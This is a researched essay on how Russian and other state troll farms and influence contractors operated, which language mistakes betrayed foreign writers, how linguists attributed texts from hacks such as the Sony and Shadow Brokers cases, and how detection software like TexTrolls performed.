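Cyber Front Z, the St. Petersburg troll factory of 2022, is a good test of the incentive account because an undercover reporter saw the instructions and Meta saw the results. Klochkova (2022) describes a day's work there in *Cybertroops for the domestic front*, an article for the news outlet Fontanka. She wrote to the recruiter late one evening and had an interview in a bar the next day. A questionnaire covered her job, studies, address, social media accounts and Covid vaccination. The recruiter told her that two or three sentences per comment were enough.

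The job paid 45,000 roubles a month (about $440 at the time) for two days on and two days off, with a target of 200 comments a day. That is about 3,000 comments a month, at about 15 US cents each. Even in a 12-hour shift, a writer would have only about three and a half minutes per comment. The organisers did not seem to care much who did which job. When too many recruits queued for the Telegram team, a supervisor asked some of them to join YouTube instead, and Klochkova did. At the end of the day, the supervisor asked everyone to count their comments and send him screenshots of them.

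Meta saw activity start slowly in the morning and surge towards the end of the day, possibly because people were rushing to meet the quota. It had seen the same pattern at troll farms in Albania and Nicaragua. Meta's automated systems caught more than half of the operation's fake Instagram accounts soon after they were created. The operation also failed to dominate the discussions it targeted. Of the 255 accounts that commented on one post by Finland's defence minister, almost 200 came from Ukraine and just over 20 belonged to Cyber Front Z.

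The organisers were careless as well. They told followers to comment on the Facebook page of Liz Truss, then Britain's foreign secretary, but linked to a fan page with about 30 followers that had been inactive since 2018. They also supplied an English slogan for the Finnish prime minister: "Stop support ukrainian nazi, Sanna!" Three weeks later, Meta had found no sign that anyone had used it on its apps. Some staff mixed pro-Ukrainian comments in with the pro-Russian ones, possibly as sabotage, and a supervisor who only counts comments would count those too.

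Meta found that most of the comments were unique and that many responded to the post above them. This fits the incentive account less well, because copying and pasting would have been quicker. Perhaps the supervisors looked at the screenshots closely enough to spot duplicates, or perhaps the writers were bored. Most of the comments were in Russian, so writing a new one took little effort. The quota still seems to have produced quick, thoughtless comments.

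### What the Social Design Agency told the Kremlin

Laine and Morozova (2024), in *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory*, describe files leaked from the Social Design Agency, one of the contractors behind Doppelgänger. One project in Germany and France had quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments under articles. Another project called for 300 comments a day. The instructions gave writers a persona, an opinion and often a length in characters. Instructions for Germany, the United States and Poland all used a 38-year-old woman as the persona.

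The Latvian campaign had a target of 40 to 60 comments a day in the summer of 2022, according to Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty*. Several dozen comments in Latvian came from profiles with English names. In February 2024, thousands of automated posts in broken Latvian called for "respect" for hockey players who had gone to a tournament in Russia. These mistakes would have been easy to avoid, but people who report their results as a number of comments have no reason to avoid them.

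The agency claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Internal records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". If the eight commentators had written everything, each would have had to write about 35,000 comments a day. Unless the total was made up, software must have posted nearly all of them.

The agency also had targets for public opinion. Its German project would count as a success if the far-right party AfD polled at 20%, and its French one if the National Rally did the same. These targets let the sponsor judge the agency by opinions instead of posts. But support for the AfD depends on rents, migration and the popularity of its rivals, among other things, and the agency could claim any rise as its own work. After the European Parliament elections of 2024, it noted the gains of right-wing parties and reported "a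 serious success of the campaign in social networks".

Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and discussed them in Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*. In some of its reports, the agency boasted of its exposure in the Western press before giving any figures for its work. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports. Rid concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin, and that its documentation was too shoddy for its claims to count as proof of anything. He also pointed out that intelligence services in the Cold War had overstated their results to get money and promotions.

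Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 leaked documents. They found that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. This weakened the incentive to write well. A clumsy sentence that leads to exposure can ruin an ordinary covert operation, but this contractor cited the exposure in its next report as evidence that the West was worried.

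The leak did not change the agency's methods much. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a second set of files. The files list over ten million views for an invented story about the Armenian prime minister's villa in Marseille, and more than 86 million for another about a flat in Dubai for Zelenskyy's mother. In May 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on 49 people who worked for the agency, including writers and translators.

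Other contractors have had the same temptation. In 2022 Meta removed a network that it linked to Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm whose fake accounts targeted Angola, Nigeria and Gaza. The network appeared to have bought likes, partly to show its clients that the campaigns were working. Veridica's opinion article *The shadow factory of influence* alleges that Kremlin-funded firms working on Moldova inflate their invoices and payrolls. It describes a department of 27 people with unclear duties, all on the same salary of 46,000 roubles. If that is right, some of the money meant for propaganda is never spent on it.

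### Paid posters in their own country

The paid posters in Moldova and China wrote for their compatriots, so they were unlikely to make a foreigner's mistakes. This makes it easier to see how the incentives affected the rest of their work.

The Moldovan network aimed to weaken the pro-European ruling party before the parliamentary election of September 2025. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) traces the operation to at least 2024. For the BBC's *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe*, a reporter joined the network undercover and was offered 3,000 lei ($170) a month to post on TikTok and Facebook. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army (II)*, another undercover investigation, found hundreds of people posting for salaries of 600 to 3,000 lei.

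These organisers did take some interest in quality. Recruits attended online seminars and had to pass regular tests. The organisers taught them to make posts with ChatGPT but warned that too much AI would make the posts seem less "organic". They also told recruits which phrases and hashtags to include, such as the accusation that the president's "regime uses children as a living currency". Hundreds of people using the same strange phrase can't sound spontaneous. The organisers wanted natural posts but found it easier to check for the required words.

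The BBC identified at least 90 TikTok accounts with more than 23 million views since January, in Moldova, a country of 2.4 million people. DFRLab put the wider network at over 55 million. Views are a better measure than posts because someone may have watched, and TikTok displays them to everyone, including the sponsor. But they don't show whether viewers believed the videos or were even Moldovan voters, and the ruling party won the election.

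King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that China's government posters are not paid 50 Chinese cents (about $0.08) per post, as the rumour behind their nickname, the "50c party", claims. They analysed leaked emails from 2013 and 2014 from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. Workers had emailed the office to claim credit for completed assignments, and the researchers extracted 43,757 posts from the archive. Extrapolating from this district to the whole country, they estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

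Almost none of the posts argued with anyone. Most praised China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and many appeared in coordinated bursts. King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to draw attention away from discussions and events that might lead to collective action, such as protests. For that purpose, a bland comment about national heroes works as well as a brilliant one. If they are right, the office was measuring roughly what it wanted, because the number and timing of posts show whether there is enough cheerful material to change the subject, even though they are a poor guide to persuasion.

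The real paid posters mostly wrote trite patriotic messages, but internet users were looking for aggressive defenders of the government. In a sample of 128 posts by people whom others had accused of belonging to the 50c party, 65% either taunted foreign countries or argued about politics. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a marketing executive.

### Buying fluency

Before they had language models, sponsors could get fluent English by hiring people who spoke it. From mid-2019, an operation linked to former associates of the Internet Research Agency did this in Ghana, where English is the official language. Its front was a supposed human rights organisation, Eliminating Barriers to the Liberation of Africa (EBLA). Sixteen Ghanaians, mostly in their twenties, worked around a table near Accra, according to MyJoyOnline's *CNN reports how Russia is using Ghanaians to interfere in US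 elections*. EBLA gave them mobile phones, American articles to read and topics such as police brutality, and told them to post when Americans were awake. One employee told CNN she did not know she was working as a Russian troll.

*IRA in Ghana* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) reports that the operation's Instagram accounts gained well over 200,000 followers, about two-thirds of them in the United States. It attributes the operation's few viral successes to uplifting posts with no divisive political theme. Much of the material was memes already popular elsewhere, so the operation used its employees' English less than it might have.

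Hiring people who did not know what they were part of both helped and hurt the operation's secrecy. Some of the accounts belonged to real people, which made them harder to find than invented personas with stolen photographs. But someone who thinks she works for a charity has no reason to hide where she is. Employees left location tags from the suburbs of Accra on posts about the United States, and gave out phone numbers with Ghanaian and Nigerian country codes. Facebook's page information showed that people in Ghana managed many of the pages.

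An office of local staff also gives investigators people to question and money to trace. EBLA's activity stopped abruptly in February 2020 after Ghanaian security services raided it, according to Africa Briefing's *CNN uncovers Russian US election trolls in Ghana*. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia-funded troll farm targeting Americans runs out of Africa* reports that they found all of EBLA's funding had come from Russia, a link that could be established without any language mistakes.

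Later in 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency tried a different version of the idea with Peace Data, a website that posed as an independent news outlet. It hired freelance journalists who did not know who was behind it. Meta describes the agency-linked operations that recruited journalists as very different from Cyber Front Z. These operations used a few credible fake accounts with matching profiles on several platforms, and their operators could keep up an elaborate false identity while dealing with real people.

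Hiring freelancers moves the language problem from the articles to the editors' messages. A freelancer who writes English for a living won't produce calques from Russian (phrases translated word for word), but the fake editor still has to commission the work, answer questions and arrange payment. Each freelancer then has emails and a payment record to show reporters if the site is exposed. A commenter in St. Petersburg who writes clumsy English makes more mistakes but leaves outsiders no such records.

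### When careless writing is good enough

A sponsor may have good reasons to tolerate careless writing. If the aim is to fill a comment section, 100 careless comments do more than 30 careful ones, and the Chinese posts suggest that this is enough for some governments. If the aim is to get people talking about a subject, as with Storm-1516's stories about Zelenskyy's shopping, even mockery may help keep it in circulation.

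Some officials may also want the West to notice the campaigns. According to a message in the 2026 leak, one purpose of these campaigns is to help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower", because running more of them around the world strengthens that image. A sponsor with that aim can tolerate being caught. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) saw a "remarkable indifference" to knock-on effects in Russian cyber and influence campaigns, which fits this explanation but also fits a sponsor that doesn't check what it is buying.

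The case is strongest for contractors. The Social Design Agency kept its client despite repeated exposure and little proof of influence, so it would have gained little from paying for better Latvian. The case is weaker for sponsors, because work that keeps a contractor in business may not change any minds. It also fails for Cyber Front Z, which tried to flood discussions but did not succeed. Cheap accounts can't fill a comment section for long when Meta's software deletes them soon after they are created.

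Employers behaved as if mistakes mattered. The Internet Research Agency tested and taught English for its American desk, and the Ghanaian operation hired a whole office of English speakers. They spent money on fluency when they wanted Americans to believe their accounts belonged to neighbours or activists, and accepted worse writing when they wanted volume. Most sponsors probably tolerated bad writing because good writing was expensive and hard to check, and they probably would have taken better writing at the same price.

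## Which mistakes give foreign writers away

Russian has no words for "a" and "the". Russians who learn English at school know both words, but at every noun they have to work out which one fits, if either. Native speakers make this choice without noticing. A writer who is tired after ninety comments in a shift will drop an article or put one where it doesn't belong.

Linguists call this influence of one language on another "transfer". It causes many second-language errors, which are mistakes typical of people writing in a language they learned after their first. In each of the invented sentences below, a Russian speaker is posing as an American.

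| Kind of mistake | Invented sentence | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | "Governor closed hospital in my town." | Russian has no articles |
| Prepositions | "My vote depends from gas prices." | Russian uses its word for "from" after "depend" |
| Questions | "Why the mayor hides this report?" | Russian keeps the word order of a statement |
| Possessives | "Two thousand Ohio's workers lost their jobs." | Russian has one case ending where English chooses between "'s", "of" and neither |
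| Calques | "After this speech I feel myself sick." | Russian adds "oneself" to "feel" |
| Idioms | "The senator let the cat out of the box." | A half-remembered English phrase |
| Region | "My neighbour in Ohio queued for petrol." | A British textbook |

Some of these mistakes narrow down a writer's native language much more than others. Russian speakers drop articles, but so do speakers of Polish, Latvian, Chinese and Korean. "Depends from" could also come from an Italian. Someone who makes both mistakes is probably not Italian, because Italian has articles, so the two together suggest a Slavic language, though Polish and Ukrainian fit as well as Russian. Botched idioms hardly narrow it down, since native English speakers botch them too, and British spelling may only reflect which textbook a school used.

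### Machine translation and pasted text

Translation software makes mistakes that a human learner would not. An older program might translate the surname of a politician called Baker as the word for someone who bakes bread, while spelling every word correctly. Analysts can test for this by putting a suspected original through the same program and comparing the output with the suspect text.

The ransom notes of WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers around the world in 2017, came in 28 languages. Language Log's *Attribution of the WannaCry ransomware to Chinese speakers* reports that the security firm Flashpoint concluded Google Translate had produced 25 of them, so their grammar is poor evidence of the writer's native language. Only the English note and the two Chinese ones looked human. The English was good apart from "But you have not so enough time", which suggested a foreign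 or poorly educated writer.

Copying leaves other traces. Monakhov (2019), in *Trolljäger*, quotes a troll factory tweet about Hillary Clinton barking like a dog. The English is fine, but the tweet ends "с помощью @YouTube", Russian for "with the help of @YouTube". The writer had probably pressed a share button on a page set to Russian. A writer who pastes from a brief might also leave in some of the instructions, such as "min. 200 characters, blame sanctions" (an invented example). That would be much better evidence of an operation than a missing article, because millions of honest people drop articles but hardly any of them have to write opinions to a minimum length.

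### Ben Nimmo's guide

In March 2018, Ben Nimmo, then at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), published *#TrollTracker*, a guide to recognising Russian trolls who posed as citizens of other countries. It opens with the complaint that people were calling each other Russian trolls on flimsy evidence.

Nimmo gave two language signals, mistakes with articles and mistakes in forming questions, and illustrated them with posts from accounts already known to be Russian. In one post, the writer warned that under Hillary Clinton "America will burn in flames of a shame". Another post read, "Why our government doesn't send us some help?!" In a video that supported a 2014 hoax about a chemical leak, an unseen man shouted at his television, "Now I wonder, what do you watching, guys?"

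He then told readers to search the account's old posts for what it had said at the time of events such as Russia's annexation of Crimea, the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine, the murder of Boris Nemtsov and the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun. An account that repeated the Kremlin's version of most of these events was pro-Kremlin. If it also made the typical mistakes and claimed to be American or British, it might be a Russian troll. Nimmo warned that some genuine users would fit the whole list and that some known trolls would not.

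His worked example was @IamJohnSmith, supposedly a Londoner, who had posted about 11,000 times in less than a year, or roughly 37 times a day. The account shared articles from the Russian state broadcaster RT, wrote about Nazis in Ukraine and chatted with two confirmed troll accounts. DFRLab judged it a probable Russian troll without listing any grammar mistakes as evidence.

RT covered the guide under the headline *Grammar mistakes mean you're a paid Kremlin troll, says Atlantic Council fellow*. VOA's *RT Distorts Disinformation Detective's Guide to Russian Trolls* replied that Nimmo had called language clues "generally insufficient" by themselves. That is correct, though the journalist Yasha Levine, whom RT quoted, had a fair point that many Russian immigrants make the same mistakes. In TIME's *How to Spot a Russian Troll*, David Patrikarakos gave cruder advice, listing few followers and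 pro-Kremlin tweets "in very poor English" among the signs.

Nimmo drew several of the guide's examples from an NBC News archive of more than 200,000 troll tweets, but he did not count how many of the tweets contained such mistakes. Readers would need that number to judge how useful a grammar check is. It would be a useful first step if one tweet in ten contained a mistake, but it would miss most trolls if only one in a thousand did.

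### Secondary Infektion

On 6 May 2019, Facebook removed 16 accounts, four pages and an Instagram account that it had traced to Russia, shortly after sharing their names with DFRLab. Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues (2019) started from those names and, in *Operation "Secondary Infektion"*, described a much larger operation they had found, which had used nine languages and more than 30 platforms. They named it after Operation Infektion, the Soviet campaign that accused the United States of creating the AIDS virus.

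A typical story began with a forged document. In August 2018, one of the operation's Facebook accounts posted a letter in which Spain's foreign minister, Josep Borrell, supposedly warned of a plot by opponents of Brexit to kill Boris Johnson. The letter misspelled his name as "Borrel". The next day, newly created accounts posted an article about the letter on Spanish forums. Four days later, "Matt Porter" published an English version on the blogging site Medium. It mentioned ministers who had resigned "in token of May's policy rejection". Accounts called "pormatt" then posted it on at least five forums. Wherever the researchers could see an account's history, the account had joined that day, posted only that article and never come back.

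The English posts repeatedly had mistakes in articles, possessives and word order, and contained Russian idioms translated word for word. A self-described American journalist in South Korea wrote, "As the saying runs, there is a shard of truth in every joke," where the Russian saying has "a share of truth." When a French translation of his story appeared on a video games forum, the only person who replied joked that the author was reporting live from South Korea for Google Translate.

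The researchers learned the most from a 2016 article about NATO and biological weapons. Several Russian blogs published it, saying they had translated it from an English website. But the English version opened with "As is known", which is odd in English news but is a translation of "как известно", an ordinary phrase in Russian news. It also contained the question "whether Ukraine could be considered the Convention member". Russian has a word that turns a statement into a yes-or-no question, and learners often translate it as "whether". The English was therefore probably translated from the Russian, which would mean the blogs had lied about where the story came from. This is a better use of mistakes than guessing a stranger's nationality, because the researchers had both versions and a specific claim to test.

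In 2020, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues extended the investigation for the research company Graphika in *Exposing Secondary Infektion*. They found at least 2,500 pieces of content, posted on more than 300 platforms over six years. The same mistakes appeared, such as "Why the truth is concealed?" and "3.15 million Germany's new citizens". They also found a fake blog post attributed to the Swedish politician Carl Bildt, which called for an inquiry into Sweden's election under a headline about Syria. The forgers had apparently pasted their text over a screenshot of a real post and forgotten to change the title.

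The case for a Russian origin had several parts:

- Facebook made the first attribution, from technical signals that outsiders could not see.
- In December 2019, Reddit tied 61 accounts to the operation, according to Graphika's *UK Trade Leaks & Secondary Infektion*.
- The operation began in Russian, with attacks on the opposition, and turned on Ukraine as Russia annexed Crimea.
- Turkey shot down a Russian jet on 24 November 2015, and the operation's first attack on Turkey followed on 1 December.
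- The language mistakes were typical of Russian speakers.

Nimmo and colleagues called the mistakes "wholly insufficient for attribution alone" but useful as corroboration. That may slightly overstate their value as corroboration, because the team had used recurring linguistic oddities, among other features, to decide which posts belonged to the operation. This helps explain why the posts they kept had those oddities, and well-written posts by the same people could be missing. Facebook's attribution avoids this problem because it came first and relied on other data.

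The researchers were confident that people in Russia ran the operation, but they could not name the organisation. DFRLab suspected an intelligence service, because the operators seemed to prefer secrecy to an audience. Nimmo and colleagues still called the organisation's identity the most pressing question in May 2020. Almost nobody read the forgeries. The operation's one real success was a leak of trade documents just before Britain's 2019 election, which appear to have been genuine and so contained no forger's English.

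A related campaign, Operation Pinball, used a fake diplomatic letter about Moldova. CyberScoop reports that the security company Recorded Future cited the letter's awkward English as evidence of forgery. Language mistakes are more revealing in an official letter than in a forum comment, because a government department is likely to have someone who can proofread, while a commenter may just be new to English.

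### Guccifer 2.0 and the Cyber Caliphate

In June 2016, a hacker who called himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed that he alone had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee. He said he was Romanian, so the news site Motherboard asked him to explain the hack in Romanian. He replied with a few short sentences that native speakers found full of mistakes, then said he didn't want to waste his time.

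Motherboard's *Why Does DNC Hacker Guccifer 2.0 Talk Like This* describes language that cast doubt on the hacker's claim to be Romanian. He used an unusual word for "watermark", and he typed the accents on Romanian letters, which native speakers usually skip in a chat. In English he sometimes left out articles, although Romanian has them. M.J. Connolly, a professor of Slavic linguistics at Boston College, saw "no smoking gun" and thought he could be Moldovan. The mistakes were good evidence against his claim, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

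Guccifer 2.0's next blog post used many grammatical articles, some of them wrongly, as in "It's a nonsense". Motherboard's *DNC Hacker Guccifer 2.0 Denies Russian Link* noted that experts had pointed to his missing articles the week before. He may have read the coverage and overcorrected, or a colleague may have started writing the posts.

American prosecutors later charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, the defendants used a server in Moscow to search for English phrases that then appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post. If prosecutors can prove this, the searches would link the post to particular people, which no analysis of his use of "a" and "the" could do.

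The "Cyber Caliphate" had a similar problem. In April 2015 it took the French network TV5Monde off the air and posted propaganda for Islamic State. The disguise misled the French authorities at first, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. Cheravitch mentions the campaign's flawed Arabic, but Islamic State had many European recruits who wrote poor Arabic too. Stronger evidence came from the attack's code, which someone had typed on a Cyrillic keyboard and compiled during Moscow office hours, Packet Storm reports. The group's website also shared a block of internet addresses with APT28, a Russian hacking group, the security firm FireEye told BuzzFeed News for *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS To Hack French TV*.

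### Taiwan, Finland and Lithuania

Someone from Beijing who poses as a voter in Taipei is writing in their first language but can still make regional mistakes. Mainland China uses simplified characters, and Taiwan uses traditional ones. Software can convert between them, but simplification merged some characters, so a program converting text to traditional characters can choose the wrong one. For example, the simplified character 发 means both "hair" and "send out", but Taiwan uses 髮 for "hair" and 發 for "send out". A post about haircut prices that used 發 for "hair" would look odd to Taiwanese readers.

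Vocabulary is harder to convert. Mainlanders usually call a video *shipin*, while Taiwanese people usually say *yingpian*, and a program that only swaps characters leaves the mainland word in place. But Taiwanese people who work on the mainland or watch its videos pick up its words, and anyone who shares a mainland text shares its vocabulary. The clues can also conflict. SecurityWeek reported that WannaCry's Chinese ransom note contained one term more common on the mainland and another more common in southern China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan.

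People sometimes say that small languages such as Finnish or Lithuanian protect their speakers because few foreigners can write them well, and this is partly true. Finnish has about 15 grammatical cases and Lithuanian has seven, so a learner can get the ending of almost any noun wrong. Neither language has articles, so a Russian writer would not make the best-known Russian mistake, leaving them out, but could still make many others. Readers also rarely see Finnish written by foreigners, so a clumsy sentence stands out more than it would in English.

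The botched Finnish leaflets of the 1930s and the broken Latvian hockey posts of 2024 fit the claim. But people remember such cases because somebody noticed the mistakes, so a well-written fake in Lithuanian would not be among them.

Sponsors can also avoid the small language. Cyber Front Z wrote mostly in Russian, even though its targets included Finnish politicians. Secondary Infektion used German and Russian to spread the story that Lithuania's president, Dalia Grybauskaitė, had been a KGB informer. Operation Pinball targeted Russian speakers in Eastern Europe, according to Recorded Future's *Intent to Infekt*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all have Russian-speaking minorities, and the difficult grammar of the national languages doesn't protect those minorities from propaganda written in Russian. A sponsor can also hire a local, as the Chinese embassy in Manila allegedly did.

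### From a language to a government

In late 2014, hackers attacked the film studio Sony Pictures and left messages in poor English. The FBI blamed North Korea. The security company Taia Global compared the mistakes with four languages and thought the writers' native language was more likely Russian than Korean.

Language Log's *Stylometric analysis of the Sony Hacking* describes how Taia Global's chief scientist, Shlomo Argamon, and his team picked out 20 phrases that are not normal English. Linguists then translated each one word for word into Korean, Mandarin, Russian and German to see whether a native speaker would say the result. Fifteen phrases matched Russian, nine matched Korean and none matched Mandarin or German, so at least four must have matched both Russian and Korean. Of five grammatical mistakes, three fitted Russian and one fitted Korean.

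The messages contained fewer than 2,000 words, while one authorship program needs 6,500 per suspect. A linguist whom Language Log consulted added that the method assumed a single first language, no deliberate mistakes and no translation software. One commenter asked whether anyone had tested the method on English written by known Koreans, whose mistakes, in his experience, seldom look like word-for-word Korean. This is probably the most serious objection, because if Koreans rarely make the kind of mistakes Taia Global counted, a low Korean score is weak evidence about whether a Korean wrote the messages.

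Argamon replied that Korean was still possible and that, if the hackers were Russian, they could have been working for North Korea. The American government later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* blames his team for both the Sony attack and WannaCry.

In two cases, the language pointed to one country and the charges to another. The analysts may still have read both texts correctly, because the mistakes in a text are evidence about its writer's education. North Korea could have used a Russian speaker for the Sony messages, or a writer who had learned Russian before English. The fluent Chinese writer Flashpoint described could have been a North Korean who had lived in China, where a defector says some of North Korea's hackers work.

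### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from America's National Security Agency and offered to auction more. Its announcement was in such broken English that many people suspected Russians, according to ITPro's *Was an insider behind the NSA hack?*. Argamon thought the author was an American faking the mistakes.

Taia Global's *Initial Linguistic Analysis of the Shadowbrokers Texts* (2016) sets out Argamon's reasons for concluding that a native speaker had written normal English and then damaged it. The texts' author dropped articles, left the "to" out of "I want to get", and wrote "they are go", but got each of these constructions right some of the time. The author also wrote "No other information will be disclosed by us publicly" without a mistake. The spelling was perfect, even in "dictatorship" and "consolation".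 A spell-checker could explain that, but Argamon would have expected it to insert at least one wrong word. The author also used phrases that a beginner is unlikely to know, such as "bidding war" and "go bye bye", and made grammatical mistakes around some of them.

Alexey Kovalev, a translator between English and Russian, told Motherboard that he also thought the bad English looked deliberate. The security expert Bruce Schneier noticed that it came with American cultural references, in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*

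The argument from idioms is fairly good, but the argument from inconsistency is weaker, because real learners often remember a rule in one sentence and forget it in the next, especially when in a hurry. Guccifer 2.0 also switched between excellent and awful English, and Motherboard's first explanation was that he had prepared some answers in advance. Argamon assumed that one person had written all the Shadow Brokers' texts, but two authors, or one author who borrowed some sentences, could produce the same mixture. He offered no probability, and said that if the writer was foreign after all, a Slavic first language was the best guess.

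Missing articles are easy to fake because the mistake is well known. Nimmo's guide warned that some Western users had begun claiming to be Russian to provoke opponents and discredit researchers. A convincing fake would also need the less famous mistakes, in roughly the right proportions, and few pranksters would know them. But a faker could write a text in good English and have software translate it into Russian and back. A commenter on Language Log suggested this for the Sony messages.

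### Jenna Abrams

Looking for mistakes can also miss a Russian troll who makes few of them. Jenna Abrams, an invented American on Twitter, was one of the Internet Research Agency's most popular creations. Nimmo's guide includes her in its section on political opinions, for a reply that seems to call Ukrainians "savages", but not among its examples of bad grammar. There are only a handful of those examples, so her absence from them doesn't establish how well she wrote.

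Lists of typical troll mistakes come from accounts that somebody has caught, and careless writers are easier to catch. Abrams's name became public through other evidence. In November 2017, the House Intelligence Committee published its first list of Twitter accounts connected to the agency. That month, "Abrams" published a blog post mocking the people who had exposed her.

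## How software detects troll writing and whom it wrongly flags

In 2018 Twitter released the tweets of 3,841 accounts that it had linked to the Internet Research Agency, and Reddit published a list of 944 suspected accounts. This data let researchers train software on millions of posts and measure how often it was right. Before then, people had mostly judged troll English by a few memorable mistakes. Most of the studies below date from 2019 and 2020, before operators could use ChatGPT to write for them.

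The tests are only as reliable as the platforms' lists of troll accounts. Reddit had private data such as internet addresses, so it did not need to rely on anyone's grammar. Vesselkov, Finley and Vankka (2020) point out in *Russian trolls speaking Russian* that Twitter's method is unclear. If Twitter picked out some accounts by their style, software that recognises that style will seem more accurate than it is. Vesselkov and colleagues also note that half of the released tweets were in Russian, and software that looks for a foreigner's English can't catch those.

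### Guessing a writer's first language

Native-language identification software guesses a writer's first language from text in another language. It looks for traces of the first language, counting ordinary choices of phrasing as well as mistakes such as the articles Russians drop. A Russian who gets every article right may still write "the mayor of the town" where an American would write "the town's mayor", and that preference can show up over hundreds of sentences.

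Developers train the software on texts by people whose first language is known. They usually count function words, such as "the", "of" and "about", which hold a sentence together but reveal little about its subject. They also use a program that labels each word's part of speech and works out how the words relate grammatically, such as which noun an article belongs to. The table compares an invented example of a Russian speaker's sentence with a native speaker's version.

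| Feature | "Governor closed hospital in my town." | "The governor closed the hospital in my town." |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of "the" | 0 | 2 |
| Nouns as a share of all words | 3 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Nouns with an article attached | 0 | 2 |

One sentence settles nothing, because American headline writers drop articles too. The software needs differences that persist in the averages.

A major competition in 2017 tested the method on language learners, who are easier to recognise than fluent speakers. *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2019) cites research on non-native speakers in Reddit's European forums, whose English was nearly as sophisticated as that of Reddit users overall. A troll who had passed an English test to get the job might be as hard to identify as these forum users.

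### TexTrolls

In *TexTrolls* (2019), Ghanem, Buscaldi and Rosso applied native-language identification to the Twitter release. They kept the 2,023 troll accounts that mainly used English and removed their retweets and non-English tweets, leaving about 1.84 million tweets. For comparison, they collected 1.95 million tweets from 94,643 ordinary accounts.

Their software counted function words, parts of speech and grammatical relations in each tweet, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each count across an account's tweets. An account whose three tweets contain "the" zero, one and two times has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. An account with one "the" in every tweet has the same mean but a standard deviation of zero. The standard deviation can therefore help identify an account that switches styles, for example between its own comments and pasted headlines.

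Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplied each of these numbers by a weight, added the results and turned the total into a probability that the account was a troll. Ghanem and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of the accounts and tested it on the rest, then repeated this until every account had been tested once.

The native-language features alone reached a macro F1 of 0.91. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are trolls, with recall, the share of trolls that the software flags:

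F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for trolls and ordinary accounts, giving both equal weight however few trolls there are. Software that labeled every account in this data ordinary would be right 98% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.99 for ordinary accounts and zero for trolls, an average of about 0.50. Classifying accounts by follower counts also scored 0.50, no better than labeling them all ordinary.

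Adding all the other features raised the score to 0.94. These included habits such as using capital letters, links and hashtags, which scored 0.88 on their own, and words that express emotions, moral judgements or doubt.

A macro F1 of 0.91 sounds as if the software caught nine trolls in ten, but it caught fewer. Average recall for the native-language features was 0.88. Recall for ordinary accounts must have been almost 1, because the software rarely flagged them, so recall for trolls was about 0.76. The same reasoning puts precision for trolls at about 92%. The software therefore caught roughly 1,540 of the 2,023 trolls and wrongly flagged about 125 of the 94,643 ordinary accounts, or 0.13%. (These are reconstructions from rounded figures.)

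Ghanem and colleagues also looked at trolls that the software missed. Most had posted typical social media material, such as "cat vs trashcan" with a link. Others asked general questions or posted links with hardly any text. When a paid writer uses posts like these to build up an account, a grammar program has little text to analyze.

### First language or subject matter?

The trolls and the ordinary users differed in more than their first language. Ghanem and colleagues found the ordinary accounts by searching for hashtags such as #trump, #debate and #vote between August and December 2016, and kept only those with an American location and an English-language interface. The troll tweets came from the whole release and could be on any subject, including hashtag games, in which users compete to complete a phrase.

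Subject matter affects grammar. Someone watching a presidential debate might tweet "He just lied again", with a pronoun and a past-tense verb. A fake local news account might tweet "Police arrest man after shooting", with three nouns and no article. Software could learn to separate these two kinds of tweet even if all the writers had the same native language. Researchers call this topic bias, a known problem in native-language identification.

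The average troll account also had more tweets in the data, about 910 compared with about 21 for the average ordinary account. An average over 21 tweets varies much more by chance than one over 910, which could help the software tell the groups apart without learning anything about Russian.

This may also explain why emotional words were useless on their own, with a macro F1 of 0.50, but reached 0.87 once the researchers had sorted the tweets into seven topics, such as "Islam and War" and "Supporting Trump". The researchers' explanation is that trolls switch emotions between topics, with fear in one and joy in another. That is plausible, and they found an account that did it. But 21 tweets spread over seven topics is only three per topic, so many ordinary accounts probably had no tweets on some topics, and the classifier could easily have used those gaps to tell them from trolls.

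Some evidence suggests that the trolls' first language helped the software detect them. The most useful features included prepositions and particles, and earlier research had found that Russians use more prepositions in English than native speakers of other languages do. TexTrolls had no comparison group of Russians who weren't trolls writing in English, which would have provided better evidence. The share of them that the software flagged would have shown whether it was picking up their first language or something else about the trolls.

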